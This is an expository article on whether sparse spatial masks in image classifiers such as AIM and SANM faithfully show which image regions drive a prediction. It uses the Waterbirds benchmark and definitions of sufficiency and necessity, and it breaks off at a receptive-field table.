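# Sparse spatial masks in image classifiers: do the highlighted regions drive the decision?

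## What does it mean for an image region to drive a decision?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "ladybug" or "tennis racket". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's labels for a set of pictures match the labels supplied with them. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a ladybug, so there is no written rule to consult afterwards. People who want to know why a network chose a label therefore often ask the narrower question of which part of the picture the label depended on.

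Some classifiers are designed to show which image regions drive their decisions. They compute a spatial mask, a grid of values that keeps some positions and suppresses the others, and classify from what remains. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) describe such a model in *AIM* and claim that it has a "what you see causes what you get" relationship between the visible features and the prediction. Judging this claim requires care with the word "causes", because "the model looks at the bird" can mean several things, some of which can be true while others are false.

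### From pixels to a label

A colour picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, often 224 by 224 positions, with one value each for red, green and blue at every position. The first layers turn this grid into a feature map, another grid in which every position holds a list of numbers describing the patterns found there. Early feature maps respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger structures such as a beak or a wing. Later grids are usually coarser. ConvNeXt-tiny, one of the networks Alshami and colleagues build on, has four stages with grids of 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions per side. The network condenses the last map into one score per class, then scales the scores into confidences that add up to one. The class with the highest confidence becomes the label.

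In a 224-by-224-pixel image, each position in the 7-by-7 grid lines up with a block of 32 by 32 pixels, but the value at that position depends on much more than that block. If each layer computes its values from 3-by-3 neighbourhoods in the grid below, a position depends on 3 by 3 pixels after one layer, 5 by 5 after two, and 7 by 7 after three. Layers that coarsen the grid make this area grow faster. The part of the image that can affect a position is called its receptive field, and late in a deep network it can cover most or all of the image.

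Applying a mask M to an image or feature map X means multiplying the two grids position by position, written X ⊙ M. A hard mask holds only 0s and 1s, so each position either passes unchanged or becomes zero. A soft mask also holds values in between, so a position where the mask is 0.1 still contributes a tenth of its strength. A sparse mask keeps only a small share of the positions. In the settings Alshami and colleagues report for AIM, training pushes the hard masks towards keeping 25% or 35% of the grid. On a 7-by-7 grid, 25% is about 12 positions.

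A saliency map can look like a mask, but it is a heatmap that a separate procedure usually computes after the model has been trained. It scores each pixel or region by its supposed importance to one prediction. Grad-CAM, a popular procedure, derives its heatmap from how the class score responds to changes in an internal feature map. Discarding the heatmap would leave the prediction unchanged, whereas removing the mask from a masked classifier would change the values used to compute the prediction.

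That is an advantage of masks, but it doesn't settle whether the highlighted regions drive the decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that must be verified like any other, and they would hold built-in explanations to the same tests as post hoc ones. They write about language-processing systems, where researchers had regarded attention weights, a rough counterpart of soft masks, as interpretable by design until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on this.

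### Waterbirds

The question matters most when a classifier can get the right answer for a wrong reason. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a dataset in which only the polar bear pictures contain snow. A network could label every polar bear correctly by detecting the snow instead of the bear. Snow would then be a spurious cue, a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means.

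As a running example, we use a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built to study this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took photographs from a collection of 200 bird species that comes with an exact outline of each bird. They labeled seabirds (such as gulls and pelicans) and waterfowl (such as mallards) "waterbird", and all other species "landbird". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto either a water background (an ocean or natural lake) or a land background (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Because the pictures are composites, anyone using them knows which pixels belong to the bird and which to the background.

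Bird and background together define four groups, and *ExMap*, a 2024 paper on spurious cues, gives their sizes in the training set:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that ignored the bird and predicted the label from the background would be right on 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures, or 95%, but wrong on every waterbird on land. Average accuracy hides this failure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the model handles worst. For testing, Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds to get enough of the rare combinations to measure. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The average is inflated because they weight the groups by their shares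 in the skewed training set, and the background-only rule would score 95% on the same measure.

*On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) added a harder version, Waterbirds-100%, in which every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land. The original, which has a few exceptions, became known as Waterbirds-95%. In the experiments of Alshami and colleagues, a ConvNeXt-tiny without any mask had a worst-group accuracy of 81.6% on the 95% version and 39.6% on the 100% version. With two classes, 39.6% is worse than chance, so the background was leading the model to wrong answers for that group.

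The labels in the 100% training set fit a background task as well as a bird task, so nothing in the set marks this as a mistake. Petryk and colleagues showed this by keeping the training set and changing only the validation and test labels to "land" and "water". An ordinary ResNet-50 then scored 86.75% at classifying backgrounds, averaged over the groups. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) used the same ambiguity to train networks for either task. With bounding boxes for only 1% of the training pictures, they steered networks towards the inside of the box to classify birds, or towards the outside to classify backgrounds.

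Researchers still use the benchmark, with some corrections. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on a version with corrected labels and on another with a different mix of species in the rare group. Most of the methods it compares had lower worst-group accuracy when the species changed, so a good score on the standard test set is weaker evidence that a model has learned to recognize birds than it appears.

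### Four things that "the model looks at the bird" can mean

A classifier labels a picture of a mallard on a lake "waterbird", and a mask or heatmap highlights the mallard. At a minimum, this means that the bird is displayed, which is to say that the explanation shows it. Anyone can check this by looking, but it doesn't yet tell us anything about the classifier.

A somewhat stronger claim is that the highlighted region overlaps the labelled object. On Waterbirds, the birds' outlines are known, so this overlap can be measured, for instance as the share of the heatmap's total intensity that falls on the bird. This measure compares the heatmap with an outline that people supplied, and does not test how the classifier responds when the picture changes.

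The other two claims are about that response. The bird is sufficient if the classifier still predicts "waterbird" when everything else is hidden, and necessary if hiding the bird changes that prediction. Each claim needs its own experiment on the model, because the result of one does not determine the result of the other.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its answer. A map that highlights the bird is plausible because a person would look there. If the classifier actually relies on water, a map that highlights the lake would be faithful, though most viewers would think it wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the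 model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case there, because the judge would trust it without good reason.

In a study of heatmaps for breast MRI, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) note that medical imaging also has this problem. A map may overlap a lesion because of image structure or preprocessing, without showing the evidence that the model used. Overlap is therefore evidence only that a map is plausible, and testing whether it is faithful requires experiments on the model. Those experiments rarely give a yes-or-no answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so perfect faithfulness is unattainable and it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and which inputs.

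### Sufficiency and necessity as formulas

Let f be a classifier that returns a label, x an image, and S a set of positions in it. Let m be the hard mask with the value 1 on S and 0 elsewhere. Hidden pixels cannot simply be absent, because the network expects a number at every position, so the experimenter also has to choose a second image a, the fill, which supplies values for whatever is hidden. Keeping only S produces the image

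$$x_{\text{keep } S} = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot a$$

and removing only S produces

$$x_{\text{remove } S} = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot a.$$

Then, relative to the fill a,

- S is sufficient if $f(x_{\text{keep } S}) = f(x)$;
- S is necessary if $f(x_{\text{remove } S}) \neq f(x)$.

Removing a region S is the same as keeping only the rest of the image, as long as the removed pixels are filled in the same way. S is therefore necessary exactly when the rest of the image is insufficient.

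These definitions follow Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, except that they also require that no smaller part of S would do. Otherwise the whole image would trivially count as a sufficient explanation. They call a set that is both sufficient and necessary "complete". Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, use the same conditions to audit classifiers of brain scans and skin lesions. In 2017, Dabkowski and Gal used a similar pair, the smallest region that alone allows a confident classification and the smallest region whose removal prevents one. In their example, a picture of seals, the sufficient region was tiny and showed little more than parts of one face with whiskers. Even a person would find it hard to recognise, but the classifier was still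 over 90% confident of "seal". The region they had to remove to prevent a confident classification was much larger.

Confidence matters because a classifier can give the same label with much lower confidence. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a ResNet-50 recognises a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels is sufficient for the same label, but with a confidence of 0.04, which is barely the highest among a thousand classes. Some definitions therefore set a minimum confidence, such as 90% of the original.

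This form of sufficiency also covers only the case where the rest of the image is hidden. Kelly and Chockler show a set of pixels that is sufficient for the label "ladybug". Uncovering at most 20 more pixels of the same photograph changes the label to "eft" (a young newt), although the full photograph is labelled "ladybug" again. Stricter definitions require the label to stay the same across many different surroundings.

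Whether a region counts as sufficient or necessary depends on the fill a, which appears in both formulas, so any such claim is incomplete without the fill. Dabkowski and Gal point out that painting the hidden part green may supply evidence for grass and so raise the score of animals that often stand on grass, such as giraffes. Blurring is gentler, but they note that it removes little from scenes with few fine details, such as a seashore. This is a problem on Waterbirds, because a blurred lake still looks much like a lake. Poolpol and colleagues removed regions from breast scans using four different fills, and the best heatmap method changed with the fill.

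### Two regions, four rules

A toy example shows how much sufficiency and necessity can differ. Suppose we divide the mallard picture into two regions, the bird and the water, and either show each region fully or hide all of it with a neutral grey fill that the classifiers take for neither bird nor water. Four classifiers each follow a simple rule for when to answer "waterbird", and answer "landbird" otherwise. All four answer "waterbird" for the original mallard picture.

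| Answers "waterbird" when it detects | Smallest sufficient region | Necessary regions | Wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|
| a waterbird's body | bird | bird | no group |
| water | water | water | landbirds on water, waterbirds on land |
| either one | bird alone, or water alone | neither by itself | landbirds on water |
| both together | bird and water together | bird, and also water | waterbirds on land |

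Under the "either" rule, the label stays the same when only the bird or only the water is hidden, because the remaining region is enough to produce it. Each region is therefore sufficient, and neither is necessary. An experimenter who removed one region at a time would see no change and might conclude that neither region matters, although removing both at once flips the label. Under the "both" rule, removing either region flips the label, so each region is necessary and neither is sufficient.

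Suppose each classifier has a mask that displays a smallest sufficient region, and the bird fills 15% of the picture and the water 60%. The mask for the "either" classifier shows the bird, since the bird is the smaller of its two sufficient regions. The mask for the classifier that responds only to the bird's body also shows the bird. The masks are identical and each correctly displays a smallest sufficient region, yet one classifier calls every landbird on water a waterbird and the other never does. The "either" classifier's mask leaves out the water, which is also sufficient. In a close-up of a pelican with a strip of lake behind it, the water would be the smaller region, so that classifier's mask would show the water instead, although its rule had not changed.

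For the "both" classifier, the mask shows the bird and the water together. A viewer who knows that the mask is the smallest possible can infer that neither region was enough alone. Without that guarantee, a viewer may well assume that the lake around the bird is incidental, and cannot tell from the display that hiding it would change the answer to "landbird". This dependence on water is why the classifier fails on waterbirds in a forest.

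In that failure the mask is even less informative, because it is empty. The "both" classifier outputs "landbird" whenever something is missing, and a completely grey picture is missing everything, so the smallest region sufficient for "landbird" contains no pixels. Kelly and Chockler's definitions allow for this case. Kelly and colleagues encounter a practical form of it in brain scans, where they find sufficient regions less informative for "no tumour" because the absence of a tumour has no location.

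In the same toy example, changing the fill changes which regions are sufficient or necessary, even though the classifiers stay the same. If the fill changes from grey to a blue that the classifiers detect as water, every region becomes sufficient for the "either" classifier, including the empty one. For the "both" classifier, the bird alone becomes sufficient, and the water is no longer necessary because hiding the lake replaces it with blue.

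All four rules fit the Waterbirds-100% training set perfectly, because bird type always matches background there. Training accuracy therefore can't distinguish them, and a single mask on a typical training picture can't distinguish the bird-only rule from the "either" rule. Errors on the two mixed groups do distinguish all four, because each rule produces a different pattern of errors.

Real networks do behave like the "either" rule on some pictures. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original confidence. Ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the area, were enough for about 80% of the photographs. They describe the result as an "or" of "ands", meaning that any one of several sets is enough, but each set needs all of its patches. It is less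 clear how often an image has several separate sets. Shitole and colleagues give an average of nearly two non-overlapping sets per image, but their breakdown lists only one for 79% of images, and these figures are hard to reconcile. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports the "either" pattern directly in certain images, where a small patch was enough to classify the object but removing it did not lower the network's confidence.

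An image can have several sufficient regions, and an explanation that shows only one may miss an important one. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, found three separate sufficient regions in a photograph of a tennis player that a ResNet-50 labels "tennis racket". Two contain part of the racket and give the label with a confidence of about 0.23. The third is a piece of the player's shorts, and it gives the same label with a confidence of 0.25.

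## How do classifiers with sparse masks work?

Chockler and colleagues found the racket and the shorts by searching for image regions that preserve a trained classifier's label. Other masks are built into the classifier, which then predicts from the regions they keep. The search methods came first, and the built-in masks use much of the same mathematics.

### Searching for a mask on a finished classifier

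Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, turned the search into an optimisation problem. They take one picture, one class and a trained network whose weights stay fixed, and they give every position in the picture a mask value between 0 and 1. Gradient descent, the method also used to train networks, then adjusts the mask values in small corrective steps. In the "preservation game", they look for a small sufficient region by trying to keep the class score high while keeping as little of the picture as possible. In the "deletion game", they look for a small necessary region by trying to make the score collapse while removing as little as possible.

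Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, write the preservation objective as

$$m^* = \arg\max_m \; f_c(m \otimes x) - \lambda \|m\|_1 - \beta R(m).$$

Here f_c is the network's score for class c, and m ⊗ x is the picture with everything outside the mask blurred. ‖m‖₁ is the sum of all the mask values, so subtracting it favours masks that keep little of the picture. R(m) measures the mask's roughness, which is how much neighbouring mask values differ. The experimenter chooses the weights λ and β.

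The roughness penalty is needed because an unrestricted search tends to find patterns that disrupt the classification without hiding the object. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and the network no longer recognised the picture. In another, the mask left a pole in place and added sharp artefacts to the sky. Fong and Vedaldi therefore penalise roughness, optimise a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and then enlarge it, and shift the picture slightly at random during the search.

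A mask found this way can expose a spurious cue. For a picture of chocolate sauce, the deletion mask covered a spoon, which one would expect to matter less than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then perturbed each object by hand and found that the spoon affected the score more than the jar did. They also looked through the training pictures for "chocolate sauce", where spoons seemed more common than jars.

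Fong and colleagues point out that the objective adds a score, an area and a roughness, even though these have no common unit. A larger λ gives a smaller mask, but nothing about the network determines which λ is right. They therefore fix the area in advance, say at 10% of the picture, and look for the smooth mask of that area with the highest score. They repeat this for several areas and report the smallest mask whose score reaches a chosen threshold, such as the score of the full picture. To enforce the area, they sort the mask values and compare them with a list that has the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones.

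For a picture of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. So even when a mask preserves the label's score, the rest of the picture may have been lowering it.

### SEAMS

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, present a current method of this kind, called SEAMS. It looks for the mask that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(A(\tilde{x})) - g(x)\|^2 + \lambda_\alpha \alpha.$$

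The function g gives the output to preserve, such as the probability of one class. The image x̃ has its hidden part replaced. A applies random crops, rotations and colour changes, so the mask has to work on many versions of the image. The budget α limits the average mask value, and the search adjusts it along with the mask. Each pixel has a positive weight. SEAMS rescales the weights to average α, then caps them at 1. Raising one pixel's weight lowers all the others after rescaling, and in practice most pixels end up close to 0 or 1.

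The masks can be tiny. For class probabilities, the average budget over ten ImageNet pictures was between 1.0% and 1.7% of the image, depending on the network. In a 224-by-224 picture, 1.7% is about 850 pixels, or a 29-by-29 square. The network with the 1.7% budget was a small vision transformer. Its class probability averaged 0.934 when a blurred copy of the picture filled the hidden part.

With a grey fill, the same masks averaged only 0.682. For a picture of a spaniel, the probability was 0.932 with blur and 0.341 with grey. Trędowicz and colleagues consider the blurred figure the fair one because the search used blur as part of its fill, and they use the gap to measure how much the mask depends on the blurred surroundings. They describe their masks as sufficient "together with the optimization composite", so it would be wrong to say that the visible pixels alone were enough for the spaniel.

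The search also settles on one sufficient region when there are several. In pictures with many copies of an object, such as a basket of strawberries, the mask tends to cover one or a few of them, because those are enough to keep the network's prediction, just as either the bird or the water was enough in the mallard example.

Masks for the same picture and class differ a great deal between networks. Trędowicz and colleagues measured overlap as the shared area of two masks divided by their combined area. The overlap was about 0.13 between the small transformer and a ConvNeXt-tiny, and about 0.6 between repeated searches on one network. The lower overlap between networks suggests that the masks reflect the network and not just the picture, though even a rerun on the same network changes a good part of the mask.

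Each search takes 2,000 steps, or roughly 40 seconds per picture on a consumer graphics card. Dabkowski and Gal had already avoided this search in 2017 by training a second network to produce the mask in a single pass, but they didn't change the classifier they were explaining. A classifier with a built-in mask consists of a selector, which produces the mask, and a predictor, which classifies what the mask leaves visible. The two are trained together.

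### AIM: masks on feature maps

AIM, the model of Alshami and colleagues, starts from a pretrained network such as ConvNeXt-tiny, which they call the bottom-up pathway. This network processes the whole picture and produces its usual feature maps, from fine to coarse. A second, top-down pathway starts at the coarsest map and works back towards the finer ones. In AIM[2, 25%], the top-down pathway stops at stage 2, so it uses the 7-by-7 and 14-by-14 maps, and training pushes each mask towards keeping 25% of its positions. AIM[1, 25%] goes one stage further and adds the 28-by-28 map.

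At each stage ℓ, the feature map S(x) goes down two branches. The first, T, applies a few small layers that put the features into a common format. The second is the mask estimator, a small network that gives each position a score for keeping it and then turns the scores into a hard mask B. The estimator also averages over the whole feature map and passes this summary to every position, so the decision to keep one position can depend on the entire picture. Multiplying the two branches gives the output of the stage:

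$$O_\ell = T_\ell(S_\ell(x)) \odot B_\ell.$$

AIM then enlarges the coarse output to the size of the next finer one, adds the two, and repeats this until the last stage. A final classifier predicts the label from the sum. Because the outputs are added, a position in the final map is empty only if every stage's mask hides it. Two masks that each keep 25% of positions can therefore leave up to half of the final map filled.

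### How a network learns yes-or-no decisions

Hard masks are difficult to train with gradient descent, which adjusts each number according to how a slight change in it would affect the error. A slight change in a position's score usually doesn't change whether the position is kept or dropped, so the error stays the same. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) solve this in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* by using random noise and replacing the hard decision with a soft one.

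Suppose the estimator gives a position an 80% probability of "keep" and a 20% probability of "drop". The method takes the logarithm of each probability, adds separate random noise to each, and picks the larger result. The noise comes from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that "keep" wins in exactly 80% of draws. The soft substitute for this choice is

$$y = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln(0.8/0.2) + g}{\tau}\right),$$

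where g is the noise for "keep" minus the noise for "drop", and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The temperature τ sets how sharp the choice is. If g is −0.5, y is 0.71 at a temperature of 1 and over 0.999 at a temperature of 0.1. If g is −2, "drop" wins, and y is 0.35 at the higher temperature and 0.002 at the lower one.

Low temperatures bring y close to 0 or 1, but they also make the gradients erratic. Jang and colleagues therefore describe a "straight-through" version, in which the network uses the hard 0 or 1 to make a prediction and the slope of the soft value to adjust its weights. Verelst and Tuytelaars (2019), in *Dynamic Convolutions*, used the two-way form of the method for spatial masks, to make networks faster by skipping the computation at positions that the mask drops. Alshami and colleagues adapted this module for AIM.

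### What AIM's training rewards

Nobody shows AIM where the bird is. The estimators learn only from the image labels, through the loss

$$L = \lambda \sum_\ell (r_\ell - \tau_\ell)^2 + \sum_\ell L^{(\ell)}_{\text{cls}}.$$

In the first sum, r is the share of positions that a mask keeps and τ is the target share. The weight λ is 6, so a mask that keeps 40% when the target is 25% adds 6 × 0.15², or 0.135, to the loss. The second sum contains a classification error for each stage. A separate classifier predicts the label from that stage's masked features before they merge with the others, so every mask has to keep something useful.

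Training begins with a target of 100%, which hides nothing. The target falls with each pass through the training pictures until it reaches 35% or 25%, then stays there. Alshami and colleagues call this annealing and use it to let the network adapt gradually. They treat it as optional because they find that the masks become sparse without it, though annealing can make them much sparser. On Waterbirds-95%, AIM[1] kept 71.5% of positions without annealing, compared with 17.7% when the target was 25%.

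They also tried the more obvious design, in which each mask hides positions before the next stage of the network processes them. With masks at three stages and a 25% target, accuracy on the collection of 200 bird species fell to 72.8%, compared with about 89% for AIM, and the masks stayed almost fully open despite the penalty. AIM avoids this difficulty with late masking, in which the backbone processes the whole picture before any mask takes effect. It is therefore unclear how much of the background has already entered the features at the positions the mask keeps.

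Alshami and colleagues nevertheless make the strong claim that, because the masks are part of the computation, viewing them "directly reveals the basis of the model's decisions". They base their phrase "what you see causes what you get" on this claim. To explain why the visible part should be the bird, they conjecture that a model that has to select a few positions will select the features that generalise best.

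### AIM's accuracy

Accuracy on unusual backgrounds partly tests that conjecture. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the two versions of Waterbirds and ordinary accuracy for TravelingBirds. TravelingBirds pairs each of 200 species with one type of background in training and shuffles the pairs for testing.

| Network | Mask | Waterbirds-100% | Waterbirds-95% | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
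| ConvNeXt-tiny | none | 39.6 | 81.6 | 59.5 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | AIM, four settings | 73.6 to 78.1 | 90.7 to 92.7 | 71.0 to 77.4 |
| ResNet-50 | none | 41.3 | 71.1 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | AIM[2, 25%] | 52.2 | 76.0 | 65.2 |
| ResNet-50 | AIM[3, 25%] | 40.1 | 77.3 | 64.0 |
| ResNet-101 | none | 36.5 | 77.6 | 19.5 |
| ResNet-101 | AIM[2, 25%] | 38.1 | 82.4 | 44.0 |
| ResNet-101 | AIM[3, 25%] | 38.8 | 82.4 | 45.1 |

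The mask improves ConvNeXt-tiny by a large margin, and on Waterbirds-100% the gains are far larger than the variation between training runs. On the same dataset, one ResNet-50 setting is about a point worse than no mask, and the other is 11 points better but with a standard deviation of 9 points. ResNet-101 gains about two points there, which is also within the variation between runs. On TravelingBirds, both ResNets improve.

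The weak results on Waterbirds-100% are unsurprising given the loss. The background always matches the label in that training set, so a mask that keeps a quarter of the grid, all of it water, can satisfy every term of the loss as well as one that keeps the bird. Something other than the loss must lead ConvNeXt-tiny towards the bird, perhaps its pretraining or which features are easier to use. The same pressure to select a few positions did not make the ResNets select them well.

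Some of the improvement on Waterbirds-95% may come from the added layers or the training settings rather than from masking. When Alshami and colleagues trained the alternative design on this dataset, its masks kept 100% of positions, yet its worst-group accuracy was 85.6% with annealing and 87.4% without, compared with 81.6% for the plain ConvNeXt-tiny. The difference is uncertain because these figures vary by three or four points between runs. Varying the target area between 10% and 40% changed AIM's worst-group accuracy by only about two points.

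Alshami and colleagues also report that AIM's heatmaps overlap the birds more in most settings and that people prefer them, which bears on plausibility.

### SANM: masks on pixels

SANM, short for spatial attention noise masking, hides parts of the picture before the predictor processes them, which makes it a case of early masking. In the design of Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, the selector is a U-Net. This type of network shrinks the picture to coarse feature maps and then enlarges them again, with direct connections that carry fine detail across from the first half to the second. Its output is a soft mask M with one value per pixel. The predictor, a ResNet-18, then receives

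$$x_{\text{masked}} = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot N.$$

This is the previous section's formula for keeping a region, with noise N as the fill. SANM scales and shifts the noise so that it has the same average and spread of values as the picture it replaces. Filling the removed areas with black would make the input very unlike a photograph. Noise is not much like a photograph either, but the predictor trains on these noisy pictures and can adapt to them. A classifier cannot adapt in this way if it is first given masked pictures after its training is finished.

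The selector and predictor are trained together on five equally weighted loss terms. One is the classification error on the masked picture. Another penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, as in the earlier searches. A third, which is new, makes the masks sparse.

### Why SANM does not simply penalise the mask's total

A sparsity penalty is necessary because a classifier trained without one will keep the whole picture. Formby and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, where the masks came out uniformly white without the penalty.

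An L1 penalty on the sum of the mask values, as in Fong and Vedaldi's objective, does not force the mask to select a region, because dimming the whole picture also lowers the sum. A mask that is 1 on 30% of the pixels and 0 elsewhere has an average value of 0.3, and so does a mask that is 0.3 everywhere. The uniform mask mixes 30% of every pixel with 70% noise, but the picture remains legible because noise differs from pixel to pixel while objects extend over many pixels. A network can easily learn to average over blocks of 5 by 5 pixels, which reduces the noise to a fifth, from 0.7 to 0.14 of the picture's own spread, less than half the strength of the remaining image.

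Formby and colleagues therefore penalise the distribution of the mask values. They describe the values in each mask by a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, which they fit using the mean and variance of the values. The loss measures how far this curve is from a target, the Beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.5:

$$p(m) \propto m^{-0.8}(1-m)^{-0.5}.$$

The target distribution rises steeply at both ends, so it favours values near 0 and 1. Its mean is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and its variance is 0.12. The uniformly dim mask has a mean close to the target's, but its variance is zero, so the penalty is high.

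This penalizes dimming, but it does not produce hard masks. About half of the target distribution lies below 0.1 and a tenth lies above 0.9, which leaves almost two fifths of the values in between. Formby and colleagues want some of this softness, to show graded importance at the edges of objects. The masks also keep more of the picture than the target suggests. Their average value over 500 ImageNet pictures was about one half, so they are less sparse than the name implies.

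The distribution also does not depend on where the values are in the picture. Ultrasound scans have large black margins, and hiding these was enough to meet much of the target. The masks therefore often kept the whole central part of the scan, which tells a doctor little about what the prediction depended on.

### Two predictions for each picture

SANM runs the predictor twice with the same weights, once on the masked picture and once on the full one. The training loss includes the classification errors from both passes. Its fifth term encourages the predictor's internal summaries of the two versions to be similar.

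| Dataset | ResNet-18 without SANM | SANM, full picture | SANM, masked picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.22 | 69.76 | 68.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.47 | 73.81 | 67.04 |
| Lung CT | 71.95 | 71.20 | 71.22 |
| Brain MRI | 88.16 | 87.07 | 86.02 |
| Abdominal and pelvic ultrasound | 95.80 | 95.80 | 95.24 |

Predicting from the masked image lowers accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on ImageNet and by 8.4 on CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. The second pass gives the accuracy of the full image, but the mask is then not used to compute the answer.

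Formby and colleagues propose comparing the two answers. They write that agreement is strong causal evidence that the highlighted region is sufficient, and that disagreement means something outside the region contributed to the full-picture prediction. The inference from disagreement is sounder, although the noise itself could also cause the answers to differ. Agreement is partly a result of training, because one of the loss terms rewards it. The "either" classifier's two answers would also agree on a mallard, even though its mask leaves out the water.

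Formby and colleagues tested whether the masks help against misleading backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasting them onto one of ten scenes, such as a beach or a forest. The ordinary ResNet-18 classified 57.23% of these pictures correctly, SANM's full-picture pass 57.31%, and its masked pass 59.97%. Both SANM passes share the same weights, so the gain of about 2.7 points seems to come from hiding part of the picture during prediction rather than from the predictor having learned to ignore backgrounds. The gain is modest, and the masked pass still mislabels two fifths of the pictures. On a separate collection of naturally misleading photographs, every version was right only about 2% of the time.

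Formby and colleagues claim less for their masks than Alshami and colleagues do. They say the masks show features sufficient for a prediction, and warn against reading them as a complete account of the decision. But they also claim "a direct guarantee about the information available to the classifier", and how much that guarantee covers depends on the design's details.

### What holds by construction

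A search such as SEAMS does not alter the classifier, so its accuracy is unaffected, and anyone can check how well the masked picture preserves the output. That check shows only that the region is sufficient with the fill used, and other regions may also be sufficient. The search may also have found an artefact, as it did with the cup. Penalties make this less likely but do not rule it out.

In AIM, the final classifier receives zeros wherever all the masks are 0, so the features at those positions do not enter the final sum. The pixels beneath them may still affect the prediction, because the masks and the features at the remaining positions may depend on those pixels. Showing which part of the picture caused the prediction, and not only which features did, therefore requires a test on the picture itself.

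SANM closes the first of these routes for pixels where the mask is exactly 0. The predictor receives only noise there, which carries no information about the picture except its overall average and spread. Pixels with a mask value of 0.1 or 0.3 still get through in weakened form, and only an experiment can show whether the predictor uses them. The selector also receives the whole picture, so the shape of the mask may carry information about what it hides.

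This complicates even the claim that the visible region is sufficient for the label. Rerunning the predictor on the same masked image must give the same label, because it repeats the original computation. A more informative test is to change the hidden pixels and rerun the whole model, including the selector. The selector may then choose a different region, which may change the label. Neither AIM nor SANM is trained to be stable under such a change.

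Neither design guarantees that the visible region is as small as possible. Both push every mask towards the same target size, whatever the image contains. If a gull fills 5% of a photograph and the target is 25%, most of the visible region probably won't show the gull, and a viewer can't tell from the mask whether the model needed that extra area.

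## Can information from outside the mask still reach the decision?

Even when a mask keeps the mallard and hides the lake, the label can still depend on the lake. Whether this can happen depends mostly on where in the network the mask acts. In *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) distinguish late masking, which AIM uses, from early masking, which SANM uses. They argue that late masking lets the background influence the decision even when the mask is perfect.

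### Late and early masking

Let f_sel be the selector, f_pred the predictor's feature layers, and m the operation that applies a mask. Let z be the summary of the picture from which the last layer computes the label. The two designs are then

$$\text{late:}\quad z = m\big(f_{\text{pred}}(x),\, f_{\text{sel}}(x)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{early:}\quad z = f_{\text{pred}}\big(m(x,\, f_{\text{sel}}(x))\big).$$

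In late masking, f_pred receives the whole picture x and returns a feature vector h_i for each of N positions. The mask then decides which vectors count. A common choice is an average,

$$z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i h_i,$$

where s_i is 1 for a kept position and 0 for a hidden one. Setting s_i to 0 removes h_i from the sum but leaves the other vectors as they were. If the network computed the vector at the mallard's breast from an area that includes the lake, that vector can carry information about water, and the mask keeps it.

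In early masking, f_pred receives only the masked picture, so none of its layers can mix the lake into the features of the bird.

### How far the features reach in ConvNeXt-tiny

How serious this is for AIM depends on the receptive field of the features it masks, which follows from the layout of ConvNeXt-tiny. The first layer, the stem, computes each value from a 4-by-4 patch of pixels, so neighbouring grid positions are 4 pixels apart. Each later block contains one 7-by-7 convolution, which reaches three positions further on every side and so widens the field by six grid steps, or 24 pixels in the first stage. Between stages, a layer merges each 2-by-2 group of positions into one, which widens the field by one more step and doubles the step size.

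| Stage | Positions per side | Pixels per step | Blocks | Width of the receptive field in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
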